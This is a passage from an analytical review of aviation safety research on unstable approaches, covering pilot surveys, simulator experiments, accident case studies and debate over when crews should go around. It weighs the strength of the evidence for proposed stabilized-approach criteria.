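| Environmental | Company support for safety | 5.08 | 5.05 |

*Why are go-around policies ineffective?* (Smith, Jamieson and Curtis, 2012) gives an example of how the parts should work together. An aircraft passes the gate within limits. The pilot has a gut sense that things are normal, checks it against the instruments and compares the result with past approaches. Seconds later, turbulence and a shift from headwind to tailwind leave the aircraft 21 knots above its reference speed and sinking at more than 1,100 feet per minute.

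The pilot now sees the threat and considers whether the aircraft is still inside its safe limits and whether a correction would work. Earlier in the approach, the crew had agreed that they might go around if this happened. The pilot remembers that conversation, knows the procedure, trusts the company to support the decision and calls the go-around. Smith and colleagues stress that all of this happens almost at once and that each kind of awareness affects the others.

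Conversely, they argue that a pilot who becomes less alert in one respect soon becomes less alert in the rest, underestimates the risk and lands. In the 2013 article they suggest that the decline starts with the company. Pilots who think nobody monitors compliance stop caring about the rule, and their sense of danger fades too.

The data can't establish the order in which the kinds of awareness declined, because each pilot gave all the ratings in one sitting, often years after the event. The assigned groups didn't differ on company support for safety, where the decline supposedly begins. They also didn't differ on knowing the aircraft's limits, so Presage's statement that pilots who landed were less aware in all nine respects depends on including the other two groups.

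A more basic problem is that the model treats a weak sense of threat as poor awareness without measuring the actual danger. A pilot who sensed little danger on a slightly fast approach to a long, dry runway in clear weather may have been right. Smith and colleagues acknowledge in the 2012 paper that they didn't sort the events by objective risk, and that the actual danger can only be inferred from the pilots' accounts.

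Presage also reports that the model classifies events as landings or go-arounds from pilots' psychological ratings with 85 percent accuracy. Presage compares this with a 50 percent chance level, but 57 percent of the accounts were landings, so always guessing "landing" would be 57 percent accurate. The ratings also came from pilots who already knew how the event ended, so predicting what a crew will do at 500 feet would be much harder.

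Presage had a commercial interest in the success of the model, which it called proprietary in a press release about the results, *Pilots' "Dynamic Situational Awareness" Key to Understanding Safe Decision-Making During Unstable Approach*. Curtis, who co-wrote the survey papers and co-chaired the Foundation's project, was also a senior adviser at Presage, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. This is a reason to rely more on the individual answers than on the nine-part theory, which few people outside the firm can have had much chance to test.

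### Memory, assignment and weather

In the assigned groups, the average landing from an unstable approach had happened 37 months before the survey, and the average go-around 38 months before. These dates are hard to reconcile with the usual rates of unstable approaches. At those rates, a short-haul pilot who makes 200 approaches a year would land from about 39 unstable approaches in five years and go around from one. The pilot's latest such landing should have been only weeks before the survey, and almost no such pilot should have had only go-arounds. Yet 27 percent of the sample reported having only go-arounds.

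The most likely explanation is that pilots don't remember, or don't count, most of the approaches that break a limit. The landings in the survey would then be the memorable ones. If even those seemed only mildly risky, the routine ones presumably seemed less risky still, so this bias doesn't undermine the main finding. It does mean the survey provides little direct evidence about an ordinary approach that is a few knots too fast at the gate.

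Hindsight is a bigger problem for the ratings of risk. Pilots who land safely have learned that the problem was manageable, while those who go around never find out and may want to remember a good reason for their decision. Both effects would widen the gap between the two groups' ratings. The regret is some evidence that the pilots who landed weren't only justifying themselves, because pilots defending that decision would be unlikely to say they should have done something else. But they were answering a safety organization's survey about a rule they had broken, and some may have expressed regret because they thought it was expected.

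The random assignment doesn't seem to have produced matched groups. Pilots based in Asia made up 27 percent of those assigned to recall a go-around but 14 percent of those assigned a landing. For South America, the figures were 2 and 11 percent. Differences this large are very unlikely to arise by chance in groups of this size. The landing group was also more than twice as large as the go-around group, which Blajev and Curtis don't explain. Presage may have deliberately assigned more pilots to landings, but that alone wouldn't change the mix of continents. The mix could have changed if pilots dropped out after learning which event they had to describe.

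The mismatch in continents involves about 15 percent of each group. Even if those pilots gave the most extreme answers possible, the mismatch alone couldn't produce a gap of 1.84 points on a six-point scale. It could produce a gap of a quarter of a point, about the size of the differences in peer pressure and crew cooperation. The survey also involved around a hundred comparisons between these two groups, so a few would be statistically significant by chance. The findings about pressure are therefore much weaker than the finding about risk.

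Even perfect assignment would have controlled only for the kind of pilot. It couldn't make the two sets of events alike, and they weren't.

| Reported in the event | Recalled a go-around | Recalled a landing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-weather (visual) conditions | 73% | 85% |
| Wind shear | 20% | 13% |
| Insufficient view of the runway or its surroundings | 19% | 10% |
| Contaminated runway | 12% | 6% |
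| Off the correct flight path | 70% | 49% |
| More than 20 knots above reference speed | 58% | 63% |

Smith and colleagues interpret the weather difference as a sign that good conditions make pilots too confident that they can fix an unstable approach. A simpler explanation is that the pilots who went around were on more dangerous approaches and recognized the danger. Both could be true. Most of the go-arounds also took place in clear weather, so the conditions probably account for only part of the gap in perceived risk. How large a part depends on the size of the deviations. The survey didn't record this, so its results don't distinguish an aircraft 21 knots too fast from one 50 knots too fast.

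### Incident reports and student pilots

Ross and Tomko tested similar ideas on their sample of 95 American incident reports. They matched Presage's psychological factors to the reporting system's human-factors categories and added distraction, for a total of nine factors, including fatigue, time pressure, communication breakdown and loss of situational awareness. They then used a statistical model to see which factors were associated with landing from an unstable approach.

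None of the nine factors reliably predicted whether pilots would land or go around. The model classified 64 of the 95 outcomes correctly, only four more than guessing "landing" every time. Situational awareness came closest: when it was coded as a factor, the odds of a landing were about 2.9 times as high, but the uncertainty range ran from slightly below no effect to almost nine times. Landings were somewhat less common when time pressure or communication breakdown was coded, though one might expect the opposite.

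This test is weak because only about 35 of the reports ended in a go-around, too few to separate the effects of nine factors. It neither confirms nor refutes the Presage results, but it suggests that the survey's 85 percent accuracy is due in large part to asking pilots about their own feelings after the fact, since broad codes for human factors predicted far less accurately.

Interviews with student pilots add some detail on how a second person in the cockpit affects the decision whether to go around. Misra, Albelo and Fraticelli Rivera (*Assessing Unstabilized Approaches*, 2022) interviewed 15 students at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida, five of whom were flight instructors. Each watched recordings of three bad approaches in a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft. In one the aircraft became too slow, in another it was 35 knots too fast at 250 feet, and in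 the third the pilot was banking steeply at 200 feet to correct for a crosswind.

Several students said they would continue an unstable approach lower with an instructor or another pilot on board than alone. They felt safer with someone more experienced there to catch mistakes. One also wondered whether an instructor would back a decision to go around or ridicule it. Others mentioned when the aircraft was due back, and said they would try to "save the landing".

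If airline pilots think the same way, two people in a cockpit can each take the other's silence as a sign that the approach is acceptable. That would help explain why so few pilots who landed recalled a prompt to go around. But the interviews are weak evidence for this. The students flew light aircraft without an airline's rules or no-fault policy, and the interviewers introduced some of the themes themselves by asking how a co-pilot or instructor might influence the students' perception of risk and which techniques the students would use for "saving" a landing.

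In the review *Unstable Approaches: Exploring the Legal, Linguistic, and Sociocognitive Dimensions*, Hazrati (2024), an air traffic controller and flight dispatcher, argues that first officers in more hierarchical cultures may hesitate to challenge a captain or call for a go-around. The Presage survey doesn't clearly support this. Pilots based in Asia and South America, where researchers have often described cockpits as more hierarchical, recalled go-arounds more often than pilots in Europe and North America did. Recruitment through particular airlines could have produced that pattern, so it isn't strong evidence against Hazrati's argument either.

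Hazrati also cites an incident report from a Boeing 737 captain who continued an unstable approach below 500 feet even though his intuition told him to go around. The captain of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, whose landing ended in an accident that injured 44 people, told investigators that he had recognized at 1,000 feet that the aircraft was not stable. He had become fixated on the runway, and he could not explain why he didn't go around. Failure to sense the danger doesn't explain why either captain continued.

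## Why crews keep to a plan that is going wrong

Plan continuation bias is the tendency to keep to a plan after conditions have changed enough to warrant a different one. Researchers call it a plan continuation error when a crew does this despite growing signs that the plan is no longer safe. The psychologist Judith Orasanu and colleagues defined that term in 2001.

Plan continuation errors are common in accidents, mostly during approach and landing, though less common than some accounts suggest. In a 1994 review, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that poor tactical decisions contributed to about two-thirds of the airline accidents it covered. Orasanu and colleagues classed about three-quarters of those decisions as plan continuation errors, which implies a share of roughly half of the accidents. Hazrati puts the share at 75 percent of aviation accidents in general, which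 is too high if the number comes from the same analysis.

### How landing becomes the default

On September 24, 2025, United Express Flight 4339, a regional jet carrying 50 passengers, ran off the end of a runway at Roanoke, Virginia. James Albright (2026), a former US Air Force pilot who writes about accidents, describes the flight based on the NTSB's preliminary report.

On the way, the first officer suggested checking the landing distance for a wet runway, but the captain declined because the airport's recorded weather gave calm winds and no rain. A controller later reported rain along their expected approach path, and they set up for a different runway. On final approach they heard the aircraft ahead report marginal visibility and bumpy air. The rain grew heavier, and the captain now asked for the wet-runway calculation, which gave a margin of about 200 feet without thrust reversers.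 The captain briefed the go-around and a diversion to Greensboro, North Carolina.

The first officer saw below 500 feet that the aircraft was high, and it was still high at the threshold. The first officer called for a go-around just past the runway markings and again about halfway down the runway, but the captain landed anyway. A bed of crushable material beyond the runway's end stopped the aircraft, and nobody died.

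The flight illustrates most of what researchers mean by plan continuation. The goal was close, with the runway already beneath the aircraft when the first officer first called, and the alternative was landing in another city. Conditions also worsened in small steps. Heavy rain and a 200-foot margin were far from the calm, dry conditions in the airport's recorded weather, but each new report was only slightly worse than the one the crew had just accepted.

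A crew can misjudge a problem even while it is shrinking. Suppose an aircraft is 30 knots above its reference speed at 1,000 feet and loses one knot every five seconds. It will be about 22 knots fast at 500 feet and 16 knots fast at the threshold. Every time the pilot looks, the speed is coming down, but the aircraft is outside the limit at the gate and still much too fast at the runway.

Workload makes it harder to review the plan. In 1990 the captain of Alitalia Flight 404, descending toward Zurich at night, noticed that the distance to the airport did not fit the other information he had. "That doesn't make sense to me," he said. A controller then told the crew to change radio frequency, and the captain did not return to the discrepancy. Sixteen seconds after his remark, the first officer saw how low they were and called "pull".

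Finally, a crew can land without making any new decision, because the landing is already under way. A go-around requires someone to decide, speak up and begin a maneuver that pilots seldom fly. *The effects of emotion on pilot decision-making* (Causse, Dehais and colleagues, 2013) points out that pilots lack ready-made responses for go-arounds. It cites an earlier study in which pilots' heart rates and self-reported workload were higher during go-arounds than in other parts of a flight.

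None of this proves that plan continuation bias caused the Roanoke overrun. The NTSB had not published its final report when Albright wrote, and saying that a crew continued because of continuation bias mostly repeats that it continued. The idea is more useful when researchers break it into parts they can test, such as whether crews accept worse conditions closer to the airport, or whether they land more often when going around has a downside for them.

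### Not noticing, misjudging and knowingly continuing

Some crews continue because they don't know that anything is wrong. In March 2017, a Boeing 737-800 was approaching Princess Juliana International Airport in the Caribbean with a rain shower ahead. The crew could see the shoreline and expected to see the runway soon. According to Hazrati, they mistook a hotel's lights for the runway and descended to 39 feet above the water. A go-around rule can't help a crew in this position until they learn of the error.

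Other crews notice the deviation but misjudge whether they can fix it. Hazrati quotes the cockpit recording from an accident in which a Boeing 737-700 was above the glideslope and the captain repeatedly told the first officer to "get down". About five seconds after the first "get down", the captain said "I got it". The captain knew the aircraft was too high, but took that as a reason to correct more forcefully.

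The captain of a Cessna Citation business jet made a similar judgment at Reading, Pennsylvania, in 2021. According to Albright, the aircraft was about 50 knots too fast at the threshold. The captain told investigators he had thought he could slow it down and land safely, and he described himself as "target fixated".

A third group of pilots know that the rule requires a go-around but land anyway. This group probably includes the captain of Southwest 1455, who recognized at 1,000 feet that his aircraft wasn't stable, and many of the pilots in the Presage survey who had discussed the deviation but saw little risk in it.

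The line between misjudging and knowingly continuing is blurry, because a pilot can be sure both that the approach breaks the rule and that it will be fine by the runway. The difference still matters for prevention, because a clearer warning helps a crew that hasn't noticed the problem, but the other two groups already know that the approach breaks the rule.

### When one pilot calls and the other lands

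Air India Express Flight 812 crashed at Mangalore, India, on May 22, 2010, after the first officer called for a go-around three times. Albright's account draws on the official Indian report.

The Boeing 737 was flying overnight from Dubai, and the captain was asleep for the first 1 hour and 40 minutes of the cockpit recording. The crew began the descent late and flew the approach at almost twice the proper height. About two and a half miles out, the first officer said "It is too high" and "runway straight down". The captain exclaimed, then disconnected the autopilot and steepened the descent. The first officer asked, "Go around?" The captain answered with a remark about the wrong localizer and glide path.

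The first officer then said "go around" and "unstabilised". The captain kept descending at almost 4,000 feet per minute while the ground proximity system gave repeated "sink rate" and "pull up" warnings. The aircraft crossed the threshold at 200 feet instead of 50, and 20 knots too fast. Shortly before touchdown, the first officer made a third call, this time over the radio, and added that they had no runway left.

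The wheels touched down about 5,200 feet along the runway, with 2,800 feet remaining. By Blajev and Curtis's rule of thumb, the extra 150 feet of height alone would account for about 3,000 of those 5,200 feet. The captain started braking with the thrust reversers deployed, then stowed them and tried to take off again, which Boeing's procedures forbid. The aircraft hit an antenna structure and fell into a gorge, killing 158 of the 166 people on board.

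The airline's written procedure required the first officer to call for a go-around if the approach was unstable at the gate, and the captain to fly one. But a go-around led to an incident report, and many of the airline's pilots told the inquiry that this added to the pressure on them.

The roles were reversed when a Cessna Citation Latitude carrying the racing driver Dale Earnhardt Jr. and his family crashed while landing at Elizabethton, Tennessee, on August 15, 2019. The family escaped from the burning wreckage. Albright describes the case in an article on a briefing by Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut. On at least six occasions during the approach, the plane failed to meet one, two or three of the crew's six stability criteria.

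The pilot flying asked, "Do I need to go around?" The pilot monitoring, who was his boss, said "No." The pilot flying had the controls and could have gone around without asking, but he evidently had doubts, and his boss's answer settled them. Both pilots said after the accident that the approach had been stable. They may have misjudged it, but they also had an obvious reason to say it was stable.

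| Accident | Who raised a go-around | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alitalia 404, Zurich, 1990 | First officer, who began one | Captain stopped it | 46 killed |
| Air India Express 812, Mangalore, 2010 | First officer, three times | Captain landed | 158 killed |
| Citation Latitude, Elizabethton, 2019 | Pilot flying, as a question | His boss said no | Aircraft burned, passengers escaped |
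| Citation 560XL, Reading, 2021 | First officer, four times | Captain landed | Overrun, no deaths |
| United Express 4339, Roanoke, 2025 | First officer, twice | Captain landed | Overrun, no deaths |

At Zurich the first officer started a go-around, but the captain stopped him. A faulty receiver was showing both pilots that they were on the glide path, and the captain apparently misread his altimeter by 1,000 feet. The first officer read his correctly, disconnected the autopilot, ordered a go-around and began to raise the nose. The captain at once said "No, no, no, no", and the first officer gave way. The descent slowed from 1,100 to 190 feet per minute, but the aircraft hit a hillside 19 seconds after the go-around began. Investigators calculated that the go-around would have succeeded if the captain had not interrupted it.

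Albright thinks crews ignore go-around calls mostly when the captain is far more experienced than the first officer. That fits Alitalia 404, whose captain had over 10,000 flight hours against the first officer's 831. Air India Express fits less well, because its first officer had 3,620 hours, was due for promotion to captain and had previously complained about another captain who did not follow procedures. He spoke up repeatedly but didn't take the controls. At Reading, the first officer told investigators that he felt "just a passenger" and saw nothing left to do short of wrestling the controls from the captain.

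A first officer's silence is only part of the problem, because these procedures required the first officer to speak but still let the captain refuse. Albright complains that accident reports never explain what should happen after the captain refuses. He thinks the first officer should take control and go around. He chose most of these accidents because somebody ignored a call, so they can't show how often a call works. The Presage survey suggests that crews often land even after a call.

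### Storms near the airport

*An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999) provides better evidence on whether being close to the goal matters, because it covers ordinary flights. Rhoda and Pawlak, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, compared the tracks of aircraft arriving in the Dallas-Fort Worth area with weather data from nine thunderstorm days in 1997. They found nearly 2,000 encounters with storms in slightly more than 60 hours of data. Crews flew through the storm in about two-thirds of these encounters and around it in the rest.

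Far from the airport, whether crews flew through a storm or around it depended on the weather. A statistical model with four inputs (the storm's intensity, the extent of light precipitation, the extent of heavy precipitation, and the distance from the airport) correctly predicted what crews would do in more than 80 percent of the test cases. Within 20 to 30 kilometers of the airport, nearly every crew flew through, leaving too few deviations for Rhoda and Pawlak to link those decisions to the weather. Controllers had a rule of thumb that pilots generally avoid precipitation of level 3 or higher on a six-level scale, but crews flew through levels 3, 4 and 5.

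Crews were also more likely to fly through a storm when they were following another aircraft, when they were more than 15 minutes late, and after dark. Airlines did not differ significantly, so a few reckless companies probably don't explain the pattern.

We would expect this if pilots become more committed as they get closer to landing, but it could also happen because an aircraft lined up with the runway has little room to steer around a storm. Avoiding the storm may mean giving up the approach, whereas a crew 60 kilometers out may only need a short detour. Radar tracks can't show whether the nearby crews underestimated the danger or decided that the alternative was worse.

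Rhoda and Pawlak counted encounters with storms throughout the airspace around the airport, including some far from any decision to land. Causse and colleagues nevertheless cite their study as showing that, in 2,000 thunderstorm approaches, two out of three crews continued to land.

### Paying people to land

Causse and colleagues tested whether the drawbacks of a go-around affect the decision to make one. They showed 12 non-pilots a simplified version of the instrument that pilots use to land without seeing the runway. Two diamond-shaped markers showed how far the aircraft was from the correct path. Participants had two and a half seconds to choose between landing and going around.

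Landings always succeeded when the markers were near the center and always failed when the markers were far from it. On the ambiguous displays, the markers were in between and landings succeeded half the time, although participants did not know the odds. In one set of trials, participants learned only whether their answer was right. In the other, they also won or lost money.

| Choice | Landing would have succeeded | Landing would have failed |
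|---|---|---|
| Land | Win €5 | Lose €2 |
| Go around | Lose €5 | Lose €2 |

Participants chose to land on 31 percent of the ambiguous displays when no money was at stake and on 70 percent when it was. Among six other people who did the same task in a brain scanner, the rate rose from 46 to 66 percent. Causse, Baracat and colleagues had earlier reported the same pattern, along with a higher heart rate with money at stake, in *Reward and Uncertainty Favor Risky Decision-Making in Pilots* (2011). That experiment involved 19 pilots, which makes it more relevant to airlines than the two smaller groups.

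The researchers interpret the change as a shift from "cold" reasoning, which follows safety criteria, to "hot" reasoning, which emotion distorts. In AIN's *Researchers Study Future, Safer Flight Decks* (2015), Dehais says that wanting to avoid a delay or questions about a go-around, for example, can trigger this shift.

But a calm participant could have done the same. On an ambiguous display, landing earned an average of €1.50 and going around lost an average of €3.50. Landing never paid less than going around, whatever the display showed, because a crash cost only €2. The only reasons to go around were the score for correct answers and the instruction to take safety seriously. Participants still went around on 30 percent of the ambiguous displays, even though they gave up money to do so.

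Causse and colleagues give two reasons for choosing these amounts. Real pilots know that a crash is unlikely while a go-around is certain to have drawbacks, so landing had to have a positive expected value in the experiment. Brain scanning also requires many repetitions of each outcome, which ruled out a rare but enormous penalty. Both points are fair, but the design leaves out what makes the real decision hard, a very small chance of a catastrophe.

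The brain scans were meant to show that emotion was involved. In the six people scanned, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with reasoning, was more active when no money was at stake, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, associated with emotion and reward, was more active when money was at stake. Six people is a very small sample for such a claim. The reported scores of about 2.3 standard deviations also correspond to a significance threshold of roughly 1 in 100, which is weaker than the 1 in 1,000 that the paper states.

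In *Affective decision making under uncertainty during a plausible aviation task*, Causse, Péran and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 15 people doing the same task. Financial incentives again increased landings only when the display was ambiguous. Participants also answered those displays faster and became worse at telling safe approaches from unsafe ones. Those who did worst had less activity in the reasoning region on the right side of the brain.

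In the larger study, ambiguity raised activity in the reasoning region whether or not money was involved, which doesn't support a clean switch from one part of the brain to another. Causse and colleagues emphasize that fewer areas responded when money was involved, but comparing two lists of active areas is a weak way to test for a difference. When they tested directly whether money changed the brain's response to ambiguity, they reported an effect in only one area, deep in the brain.

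The behavioral result is more useful than the images. A penalty for going around made people land more often when the evidence was unclear, but made no difference when it was clear. Stabilized approach criteria are supposed to make the evidence clear, since a speed 25 knots above reference plainly exceeds a 20-knot limit. A pilot who instead wonders "can I still land safely from here?" is again judging unclear evidence, and the delay and fuel use of a go-around can sway the decision toward landing.

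### What experience teaches

A pilot who lands from an unstable approach will almost certainly do so without an accident. IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. If 65 percent of those happened during approach and landing, that is 0.86 per million flights. Even if unstable approaches caused all of them, at 40,000 unstable approaches per million flights the risk of an accident would be only about 1 in 47,000 per unstable approach.

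That is a deliberate exaggeration, because many landing accidents follow stable approaches. If unstable approaches contributed to 14 percent of all accidents, as IATA found for 2011 to 2020, the figure would be about 1 in 216,000.

A short-haul pilot who makes 200 approaches a year for 30 years will have about 240 unstable ones and, at the usual compliance rate, will land from 233 of them. Even at 1 in 47,000 per landing, the chance that any of them ends in an accident is about half a percent, or one such pilot in 200.

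Their experience would look much the same if the danger were far greater. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per landing, nearly 80 percent of these pilots would still finish their careers without an accident. A pilot therefore can't tell from their own record whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or nearly 50 times smaller. Across the industry, the two risks would produce very different accident totals. There would have been about 1.5 million unstable approaches in 2025, and even the lower risk means 33 accidents a year.

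Airlines have only slightly more evidence. An airline with 500 flights a day would have about 7,300 unstable approaches a year. At one accident per 47,000 unstable approaches, it would have an accident about every six years. At one per 216,000, it would have one about every 30 years. Managers who judge the rule by their own airline's accidents could easily conclude that ignoring it does no harm.

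Outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, makes crews more likely to keep to a failing plan. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* reports that Ana Martins and colleagues found this bias among experienced pilots in simulated scenarios. A safe landing makes the decision to continue look sound, while the only results a crew can see from a go-around are a delay and the cost of extra fuel.

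When a whole group learns this way, its members come to accept repeated rule-breaking as normal because nothing bad follows. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this idea, called normalization of deviance, to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the booster seals on earlier flights that returned safely, and had come to treat it as an acceptable risk.

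On an airliner, the process could start with a captain who lands 22 knots too fast without trouble. Nobody mentions it, so 22 knots seems acceptable the next time, and then perhaps 25. First officers see captains do this and later do it as captains themselves. Eventually crews treat the speed at which somebody becomes uncomfortable as the limit, whatever the manual says. Blajev and Curtis similarly found that the industry's collective norm is to accept noncompliance.

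That finding fits normalization of deviance, but it doesn't show that pilots' standards slipped over time. A recent slip should have lowered compliance, but compliance had long been steady when Blajev and Curtis asked about it. Either standards stopped slipping before anyone measured compliance, or most crews never followed the rule.

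## Whether the stabilized approach criteria mark real danger

Crews may never have followed the rule because it requires a go-around too early. On this view, an aircraft outside a limit at 1,000 or 500 feet is usually easy to correct, and experienced pilots know it. One of Blajev and Curtis's main findings is that pilots don't see the criteria as realistic. In *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, Campbell, Zaal and colleagues call this one of the largest reasons for noncompliance. They write that pilots may have to track eight parameters, and that some airlines allow a speed range of only 10 knots, which is hard to hold in gusty wind.

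The Foundation's 2000 criteria also contain an exception that makes the gates look arbitrary. A crew on a circling approach, in which the pilots maneuver by sight to line up with the runway, has until 300 feet to level the wings. Blajev and Curtis think a pilot could easily conclude that being off the path until 300 feet is safe on a straight-in approach too.

But before their first simulator experiment, Campbell and colleagues asked the 36 participating pilots about their airline's criteria, and 34 said they were satisfied.

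### Where pilots would draw the line

The Presage survey included a separate experiment on pilots' personal limits. Each pilot read about a hypothetical flight, with the wind, runway length and braking conditions varied at random. The pilots then said how large a deviation in flight path, speed or sink rate would make them go around at various heights. Presage told them to ignore company rules and use their own judgment of risk.

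Pilots said they should be on the correct path by about 800 feet but could still fix excess speed or sink rate until about 500 feet. Poor braking conditions had a particularly large effect on how much deviation they would accept.

Blajev and Curtis read these answers as a sign that the rule is out of line with pilots' judgment. That is true of the 1,000-foot gate, but the average pilot's limits were as strict as the 500-foot gate for clear weather on speed and sink rate, and stricter on flight path. Most of the landings that pilots recalled in the survey were in clear weather, from approaches that the average respondent would apparently have abandoned.

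Blajev and Curtis don't report how widely pilots' limits varied around the average, though. If the limits were spread evenly around 500 feet, half the pilots would still accept corrections below it. The pilots were also answering a questionnaire, not deciding during a real approach with passengers to deliver.

Six North American airlines separately collected 2,035 responses to a question about the lowest height from which a crew could safely go around. Two flew international jets, three flew regional jets, and one flew regional turboprops. The table shows some of the answers.

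| Situation | Named 1,000 ft | Named 500 ft or higher | Named 200 ft or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaps or gear not set for landing | 38% | 81% | 88% |
| Sink rate slightly over 1,000 ft per minute | 12% | 51% | 77% |
| 20–25 knots above reference speed | 13% | 43% | 72% |
| Slightly more than one dot above the glideslope | 9% | 36% | 58% |
| Unstable, with poor braking | 31% | 65% | 77% |
| Unstable, with a runway 10% longer than required | 22% | 62% | 76% |
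| Unstable, with a runway twice as long as required | 18% | 50% | 67% |
| Stable, in good conditions | 3% | 18% | 31% |

Pilots treat an aircraft that isn't set up for landing differently from one that is too fast or too high. For excess speed, most chose a height below 500 feet, which suggests they would allow themselves more time to correct it than the rule does.

The wording of the question makes these answers hard to use, however. The question was about the safety of the maneuver, but Blajev and Curtis treat the answers as views on when a crew should go around. A pilot might believe that a go-around is safe from 100 feet and still think that a crew should begin one at 500. Taken literally, the answers show that most pilots misjudge how late a go-around is safe. Even for a stable aircraft in good conditions, only 21 percent chose the real limit, which is just before the crew activates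 the thrust reversers.

### What happened when pilots had to land

If the gates are too high, aircraft outside the limits at 500 feet should still land well. Campbell and colleagues tested this by forbidding go-arounds. In their first experiment, in 2017, 18 crews, each a captain and a first officer from the same airline, flew full-motion simulators of a Boeing 747-400, a Boeing 737-800 and an Airbus A330-200. In the second, a year later, 12 other crews flew the 737 and the A330.

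Every run began with the aircraft at a set height on final approach to San Francisco, already configured for landing. The pilots flew without autopilot or automatic thrust and had to land even if they thought it unwise. The researchers deliberately made the task hard, with moderate turbulence, a wet runway and the aircraft at its maximum landing weight.

| Condition | First experiment | Second experiment |
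|---|---|---|
| Starting height | 500, 300 or 100 ft | 500 or 300 ft |
| Above the glideslope | Up to 1.5 dots | 0 or 1 dot |
| Right of the localizer | Up to 1.5 dots | 0 or 1 dot |
| Above target speed | 0, 10 or 20 knots | 5, 10 or 15 knots |
| Sink rate | 1,000 to 1,500 ft per minute | 1,200 ft per minute |
| Wind | 10-knot tailwind | 10-knot tailwind or 20-knot crosswind |
| Visibility | Unlimited | Unlimited or 3 miles |
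| Runway length | 11,870 ft | 7,500 ft |
| Landings, excluding training and extra runs | 3,024 | 1,008 |

The target speed is the reference speed plus a correction for wind. A landing counted as good if the aircraft touched down between 1,000 and 2,000 feet past the threshold, with its wheels on either side of the centerline and a sink rate of no more than 6 feet per second. Campbell and colleagues used statistical models to estimate how the aircraft's state at 500, 300 and 100 feet affected the touchdown.

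| Deviation | Effect when present at 100 ft | Effect when present at 300 or 500 ft |
|---|---|---|
| Above the glideslope | Touchdown farther along the runway | Slightly harder touchdown |
| Too fast | Touchdown farther along, and harder in one aircraft type | Small effects on all three landing measures |
| Off the localizer | Touchdown farther from the centerline, earlier and harder | Slightly farther from the centerline and earlier |
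| High sink rate | Earlier and harder touchdown | Small effects from 500 ft, none detected from 300 ft |

A deviation at a height of 100 feet could move the touchdown point by about 500 feet along the runway or, in one aircraft type, about 20 feet sideways. When the deviation came at 300 or 500 feet, those shifts were about 100 feet and 2 feet. Campbell and colleagues concluded that a crew at 100 feet is too close to the runway to correct an unstable approach, but that a crew at 300 feet can do so about as well as one at 500.

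This is good evidence that a trained crew can usually recover below the existing gates. It is weaker evidence about ordinary flights, because the researchers told the pilots exactly how far off they were before each run, while a real crew has to notice the deviation first. A crew that is 20 knots fast at 500 feet may also be behind on its checklists or still waiting for the flaps, and the experiments left those problems out.

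The tests at 300 feet were also gentler in that runs started at most one dot off the path, compared with up to 1.5 dots at 500 feet. Runs that started higher and were still off the path at 300 feet supplied some of the missing data.

Campbell and colleagues recommend using the same criteria in cloud and in clear weather, partly because they say wind and visibility had little effect on touchdown compared with the state of the aircraft. Their second experiment contradicts this for wind, which affected touchdown more than any other variable. The tests were too mild to show whether visibility matters. An aircraft at 500 feet is less than two miles from touchdown, so even with three-mile visibility the pilots should have been able to see the runway throughout.

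A more basic limit is that the models describe typical landings, and very few landings end in accidents. If one unstable approach in 1,000 ended in an accident, these 4,032 landings would have included about four accidents. At the illustrative rate of 1 in 47,000 used earlier, the expected number is less than 0.1. The experiments can't distinguish between those two risks or show whether continuing to 300 feet would raise either of them.

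### The Foundation's 2017 proposal

Blajev and Curtis had already proposed moving the mandatory go-around to 300 feet. They wanted a rule that pilots and managers would accept, and that would not force crews to abandon very low-risk approaches for go-arounds, which have their own dangers. Their proposal separates three things that the existing gates combine: whether the aircraft is configured, whether it is stable, and whether the crew must go around.

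| | Criteria of 2000 | Proposal of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| At 1,000 ft | Go around if unstable in cloud or poor visibility | Check that flaps and gear are set |
| At 500 ft | Go around if unstable in clear weather | Check that the approach is stable |
| At 300 ft | No separate check | Go around if unstable |
| Speed | Reference speed to 20 knots above it | Reference speed to 10 knots above it |

A crew may continue past 1,000 or 500 feet only if it can realistically meet the requirement at the next gate. If something is wrong, the pilot monitoring repeats the callout ("flaps", for example) about every 50 feet until the pilot flying corrects it. The same heights apply in all weather, although an airline can move the 1,000-foot check to between 800 and 1,500 feet to suit its aircraft.

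The proposal applies later in the approach than the old rule, but its speed limit at 300 feet is stricter. An aircraft 15 knots above its reference speed at that height is within the limits set in 2000 but would have to go around under the proposed ones.

Blajev and Curtis support the speed limits by noting that an airliner with its gear and landing flaps out loses 10 to 20 knots per nautical mile on a three-degree path. At the middle of that range, it loses 25 knots between 1,000 and 500 feet, and another 10 between 500 and 300. An aircraft 20 knots too fast at 500 feet would therefore just meet the new limit at 300, and one 25 knots too fast would exceed it.

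For the height of the last gate, they consider an aircraft sinking at 1,500 feet per minute, about twice the normal rate, with its engines at idle. American certification rules allow eight seconds for the engines to reach the thrust needed to climb. If the aircraft started at 300 feet and kept sinking at 25 feet per second throughout, it would lose 200 feet and have 100 left. Two less pessimistic estimates give losses of about 100 feet and 64 feet.

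An aircraft can therefore go around from 300 feet if the crew acts at once. In the most pessimistic case, a four-second delay would use up the remaining 100 feet.

Under the proposal, crews below 300 feet would also stop calling the aircraft "unstable" and treat it as being in a "condition to go around". Martin Smith of Presage argues that this wording gives pilots permission to act. The idea is plausible, but neither the survey nor the simulator experiments compared the two phrases.

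The Foundation did not formally adopt the criteria in 2017, because the project's review committee wanted an operational trial first. Campbell and colleagues write that several airlines have since revised their own criteria, but they don't name the airlines or say whether compliance improved.

### Testing a gate at 300 feet

In 2018 the FAA and NASA researchers tested a similar gate in a third simulator experiment, with the same 12 crews as the second. *Pilot Evaluation of Proposed Go-Around Criteria for Transport Category Aircraft*, by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues, describes the experiment. At 300 feet, the aircraft had to be at its target speed or up to 10 knots faster, less than one dot off the glideslope and localizer, and free of terrain warning alerts. The alert condition replaced the fixed limit on sink rate, which had made little difference to landings from 300 feet.

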